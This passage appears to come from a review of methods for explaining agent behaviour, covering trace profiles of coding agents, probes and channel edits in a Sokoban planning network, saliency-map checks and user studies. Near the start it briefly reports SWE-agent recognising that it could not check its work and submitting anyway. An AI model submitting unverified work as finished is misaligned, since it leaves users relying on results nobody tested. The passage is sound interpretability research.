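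Different samples of runs from one agent gave similar profiles, and the differences between agents were clearly larger. For example, reasoning made up 24.0 per cent of the labels for a coding agent called HyperAgent and 15.7 per cent for SWE-agent. The cause of these differences is less clear. None of the 100 bugs in the HyperAgent sample is on the list of bugs it solved, so its profile may partly reflect the fact that these runs failed.

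Fine labels did draw attention to one suspicious pattern, in which SWE-agent recognised that it couldn't check its work and submitted it anyway. This happened in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. Profiles also leave out the order of events, so runs A and B above have the same profile of three reads, one edit and one test.

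### Why written reasoning is not proof of a cause

The text a model writes before a tool call often reads like an explanation of the call. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, SWE-agent wrote that it could not run a Django web server and would therefore submit its changes. The log shows that this sentence came before the submission, but not that the agent would have tested the changes if a server had been available. An earlier error message might have led to both the sentence and the submission, or the model might have submitted at that point even if it had written something else.

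The sentence could still have had an effect, because the model's own text becomes part of its input. An analyst could test this by restarting the run from that point many times, half with the sentence and half without it, and comparing how often the agent submits. Many reruns are needed because the model's output varies by chance.

Liu and colleagues leave reasoning out of their graphs, partly because they take every action to result from the reasoning before it. Their study doesn't test this assumption, though it makes the graphs easier to draw. The amount of reasoning can also be a misleading guide to the action that follows. Jyu and colleagues found that agents sometimes ran complex commands after very little written thought and wrote at length before trivial ones.

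*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws an agent's thoughts, actions and results as separate nodes and lets people label the links between them. For example, if a test fails, the link to the next thought is "informative" if the thought uses the failure to plan a fix, and a "misinterpretation" if it draws the wrong conclusion. Five researchers who tried the tool gave it a median of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, although at least one gave the lowest possible score for whether the graph made sense without guessing. The labels record how a person reads the text, so a link marked "informative" is not evidence that the result changed the agent's behaviour.

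Written reasoning therefore belongs in its own row, beside the tool calls and their outputs, so that a reader can compare them. One of the six people who used Atlas for about a week had thought, from the agent's chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset.

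## Testing whether the picture is right

A sentence in an agent's log, a memory unit that changes colour or a bright patch on an attention map can suggest why an agent acted, but it may be a coincidence or a side effect of the real cause. An analyst can use the suggested explanation to make a prediction and check it on new episodes. The analyst can then change the supposed cause while the agent runs and compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere.

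Suppose that in a heat map of the T-maze agent, unit 12 is orange after a left light and blue after a right one. If unit 12 remembers the light, its sign at step 10 should match the turn at step 11. The analyst writes this prediction down before recording 20 new episodes, because one of the 128 rows in the heat map could show such a pattern by chance. If the prediction holds, the analyst reverses the unit's sign at step 5 and checks whether the agent turns the other way. As a control, the analyst does the same to another unit with values of about the same size. If both changes send the agent the wrong way equally often, the agent may just be easy to disturb.

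Few studies complete all these steps. For example, the test that removed half of DRLViz's memory units had no matched control. IMPACT-VLA and the tests that shortened an agent's memory window did measure effects on success. The most complete example is a study of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### An agent that plans on a map

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The whole board is visible, so the agent doesn't need to remember hidden facts, but it can use its memory to plan.

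The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an LSTM whose memory is a stack of maps instead of a list of numbers. Each of its three layers has 32 maps, called *channels*, with one number for every square of the board. A *convolution* updates each square from the 3 by 3 block around it, so information travels one square per convolution. The three layers run three times before each move. An analyst can lay any of the 96 channels over the board and look for a pattern.

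Researchers already suspected that this network planned, because it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move. But learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement.

### Decoding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first guessed that a plan would contain, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

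They trained *linear probes* to read these answers from the memory. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each answer using a weighted sum of the memory values at a square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. To correct for this, they used a metric that counts all five answers equally. They also trained probes on the board itself, to check whether the plan could be predicted without the network's memory. The probes trained on the memory did far better.

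The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

The arrows could still have been a by-product of some other process, so Bush and colleagues altered the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The change counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size at the same squares.

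| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters most for the box's route in layer 1, where random numbers succeeded more than half as often as the probe's weights. Any strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The random results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. The 200 levels of each type are rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs, so the effective sample is smaller than 200.

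### Reading moves directly from the channels

A probe combines all the channels in a layer, including some that may only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the channels of another DRC network one by one and found that many directly represent future moves. If a "down" channel has a high value on a square, a box that reaches that square will move down.

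| Group | Channels | What the values represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move only |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

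The box, agent and combined channels make up the 59 *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the memory can hold two plans for one square, such as first a push to the right and later a push down.

Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so an analyst who overlaid the raw values could see a path running through a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues tried shifts of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one at which the objects on the board and the agent's future moves best predicted the channel's values.

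People labelled the 96 maps by eye, so the labels need testing. The researchers first measured how well each path channel predicted movement at different numbers of steps ahead. The short-term channels did well up to about ten steps, and the long-term channels did well at greater distances.

### Removing what the memory carried forward

Next, they removed the stored part of the plan by setting a channel's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute the channel from the current observation. Setting the channel permanently to zero would also have removed everything the network computes from the current board, and would have left the values further from those the network normally encounters.

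| Channels whose past was removed | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |

Comparing 59 channels with 37 would be unfair, because removing more channels should do more damage. With 37 in each group, removing path channels still did about four times as much damage as removing the others. This is strong evidence that path channels carry most of the long-term plan.

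A stricter control would match the channels by activity as well as number, since setting a more active channel to zero is a bigger change. The 10.5 per cent fall does not mean that the other channels are unimportant, because they include the next-action channels, which the network uses to choose its move. Their past activity matters little because they represent only the next move.

### Forcing a different move

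The researchers then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. They tried this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of edits based on probes.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
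| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The highest score is the weakest evidence about planning because the channels edited in that test feed the part of the network that picks the action, so editing them is close to editing the action itself. The 86.3 per cent for box movement is more informative because the box-movement channels hold the route from which the network derives its next move.

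The agent-movement channels did much worse. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test didn't separate those moves from the rest. This is plausible and would be easy to check by scoring the moves without a push separately. Without that check, the evidence that these channels control the agent's path is weaker than the evidence for the box channels.

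The agent probe's 20.7 per cent is compatible with the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues achieved, because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues changed several squares repeatedly on levels with two known routes, whereas this test tried to change single moves on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to weights on channels that correlate with the plan without causing the action, so a probe can predict behaviour well even if it is poor at changing it.

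### Predicting a strange choice

An explanation gains more support when it predicts something surprising. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights and found that it extends routes from both boxes and targets, and that stronger routes suppress weaker ones. They inferred that the network usually takes the shortest route because that route is the first to connect, not because the network compares the lengths of complete routes.

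To test this, the researchers started the agent's memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The agent chose the longer route, although each extra step reduced its score by 0.1 points. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the agent chose the shorter one. The test covered only one level, but an agent that compared lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

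A picture of the channels also suggested how to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the values along a route faded before the route was complete. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, which raised the largest size at which the network could solve one zigzag puzzle from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could make the memory chaotic.

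### What the Sokoban account leaves out

More than a fifth of the channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues call them not very useful, but they may contain part of the plan. A simple model based on objects and future moves predicted these channels' values with a correlation of 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for the combined path channels. The researchers also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan.

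They looked for the same structure in four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting points. A program that labelled channels by how well they predicted movement found 28 to 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four also had weights that extend routes. The program's labels are approximate, scoring only 73.7 per cent when compared with the hand-made labels on the original network. They replicated only the structural findings, and the removal and editing scores come from the original network. All five networks have the same design and play the same game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network, but that does not show that it plans in the same way.

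### Stories from saliency maps

Researchers have rarely tested explanations based on saliency maps in this way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. For example, one claim was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, but it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

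Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how it should behave as a result. They tested three such claims using Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers move objects and then redraws the screen.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The first claim was the popular one that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlight should have followed the tunnel if the agent recognised tunnels in general. Instead, it became fainter on the left and brighter on the right, so the claim does not hold for every tunnel. The test measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in some positions.

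In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the score on the screen. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright on the map. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how. Some of the drop in reward may also have come from unfamiliar numbers, since the countdown began at 3,000.

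The last claim was that enemies in Amidar look brighter on the maps as they approach the player, which was the researchers' impression from viewing them. Across 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. Plotting distance against brightness would have cast doubt on the claim before any experiment.

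### Checking the map against a randomised network

Some saliency maps look convincing because they highlight objects that stand out in the image, regardless of what the network has learned. A *sanity check* replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

Huber, Weitz and André (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran this check on 1,000 steps of play by Pac-Man agents. Their maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those in the final layers, which convert what the network has detected into a value for each action. The maps could therefore indicate which parts of the screen the network used, but were less suited to explaining why it preferred moving left over moving right.

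The result of this check also depends on the similarity measure. One measure stayed high partly because the maps were mostly blank, and blank areas match each other. A map that passes the check may still be wrong, because it can depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong object.

### Interventions that create impossible states

Many saliency methods blur or grey out part of the image. The agent may then react to how strange the altered image looks, as it may with IMPACT-VLA's average images. Changing the game and redrawing the screen avoids this problem but can alter too much at once. If a researcher moves the player, the player's distance from every enemy changes, and the researcher can't tell which distance mattered. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causality.

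Changes to memory carry the same risk. If unit 12 of the T-maze agent normally stays between −0.9 and 0.9, setting it to 5 might force a left turn by overwhelming the other units. A safer test is to copy the whole memory at step 5 from a right-light episode into a left-light one. The corridor looks the same in both, so the agent continues from a combination of memory and image that occurs in normal episodes. If it then turns right, the memory at step 5 contained the information about the light.

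Copying only unit 12 would test that unit more directly, but the resulting mix of old and new values might be a state that never occurs in normal play. The analyst can measure how far this state is from the recorded ones before trusting the result. Each test should also start from a fresh copy of the episode, so that one change doesn't affect the next test.

### Whether pictures help people understand an agent

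A correct picture is of little use if people misread it, so the best studies test people with questions that have known answers. Huber and colleagues, for example, trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One was rewarded with the normal game score, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

The researchers divided 133 people into four groups. Each group watched clips selected either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks important but varied moments, with or without saliency maps. Participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects as the most important to it. The researchers had decided in advance how to score these choices.

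Using selected clips instead of random ones significantly improved the scores, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). Adding maps did not significantly improve the scores (p = 0.965 with random clips and 0.514 with selected ones). If the tests were only for an improvement, as the reporting suggests, the value of 0.965 means that people who saw maps with random clips tended to do worse than people who saw random clips alone. The study found some evidence that the maps helped people see what information an agent relied on. But its maps did poorly on part of the sanity check, so we can't tell from this study whether better maps would help.

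The type of map can make a large difference. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps of a chess program's move. Their method, SARFA, highlights pieces that affect the chosen move more than its alternatives. They compared it with methods from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) and *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018).

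| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| *Transparency and Explanation* | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Two of the three maps were worse than no map, although the paper's text contradicts its own figures by describing the last method as slightly better than no map. Solving a puzzle is also different from understanding the program, because a map of a strong program's move works as a hint. The study did not ask players to predict what the program would do in other positions.

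Saliency maps can help people notice a fault in an agent. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, participants watched a Breakout agent that had learned to rely on hint dots added to the screen. From video alone, 67.7 per cent thought it mainly used the ball. After they saw the saliency maps, the same percentage correctly said it relied on the dots.

But a saliency map that makes people more suspicious can mislead them about an agent that works well. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that saliency maps helped people predict when an image classifier would be wrong, but made them worse at predicting when it would be right. A study that used only faulty agents would miss this effect.

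### Accuracy and satisfaction

A newer experiment measured people's accuracy separately from their opinions. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Both groups watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world where the recipes included ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to choose which object it was and what had happened to it, and a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being correct.

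Both groups saw the video and four snapshots. The second group also saw generated images of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. This group identified the causes significantly more accurately and reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort.

This is good evidence that the images helped people diagnose these failures. However, the images almost revealed the answer, because a viewer could compare each one with the matching snapshot and look for the difference. Participants were not asked to predict the agent's behaviour in a new scenario or to fix the problem by rearranging the world.

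Other studies measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) tested PolicyExplainer, an interactive tool for asking an agent about its choices, on ten computer science students. The students said when they thought they understood an explanation and then rated it, but the researchers did not check in these tasks whether that understanding was correct. The students strongly preferred the tool to written explanations, some of which they gave up on.

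Ratings can look like measurements of accuracy. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave diagrams of local causes an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies, but the second score is still the participants' opinion.

Giving people set tasks can reveal mistakes that such ratings miss. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets people search for clips of a driving agent by specifying a situation. Some participants confused a car behind the agent with a car in front of it, and others ignored the limits they could place on the agent's path. Many said their understanding improved with practice.

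A picture of an agent's memory needs a test of this kind. For the T-maze agent, two groups could study the same complete episodes, one with a chart of the memory and one without. They would then watch steps 5 to 10 of new episodes and predict the turn at step 11. People who saw only video of the bare corridor would have to guess, and would be right about half the time. If the group with the chart did better, its members would have learned to read the memory, whether or not they found the chart clear.
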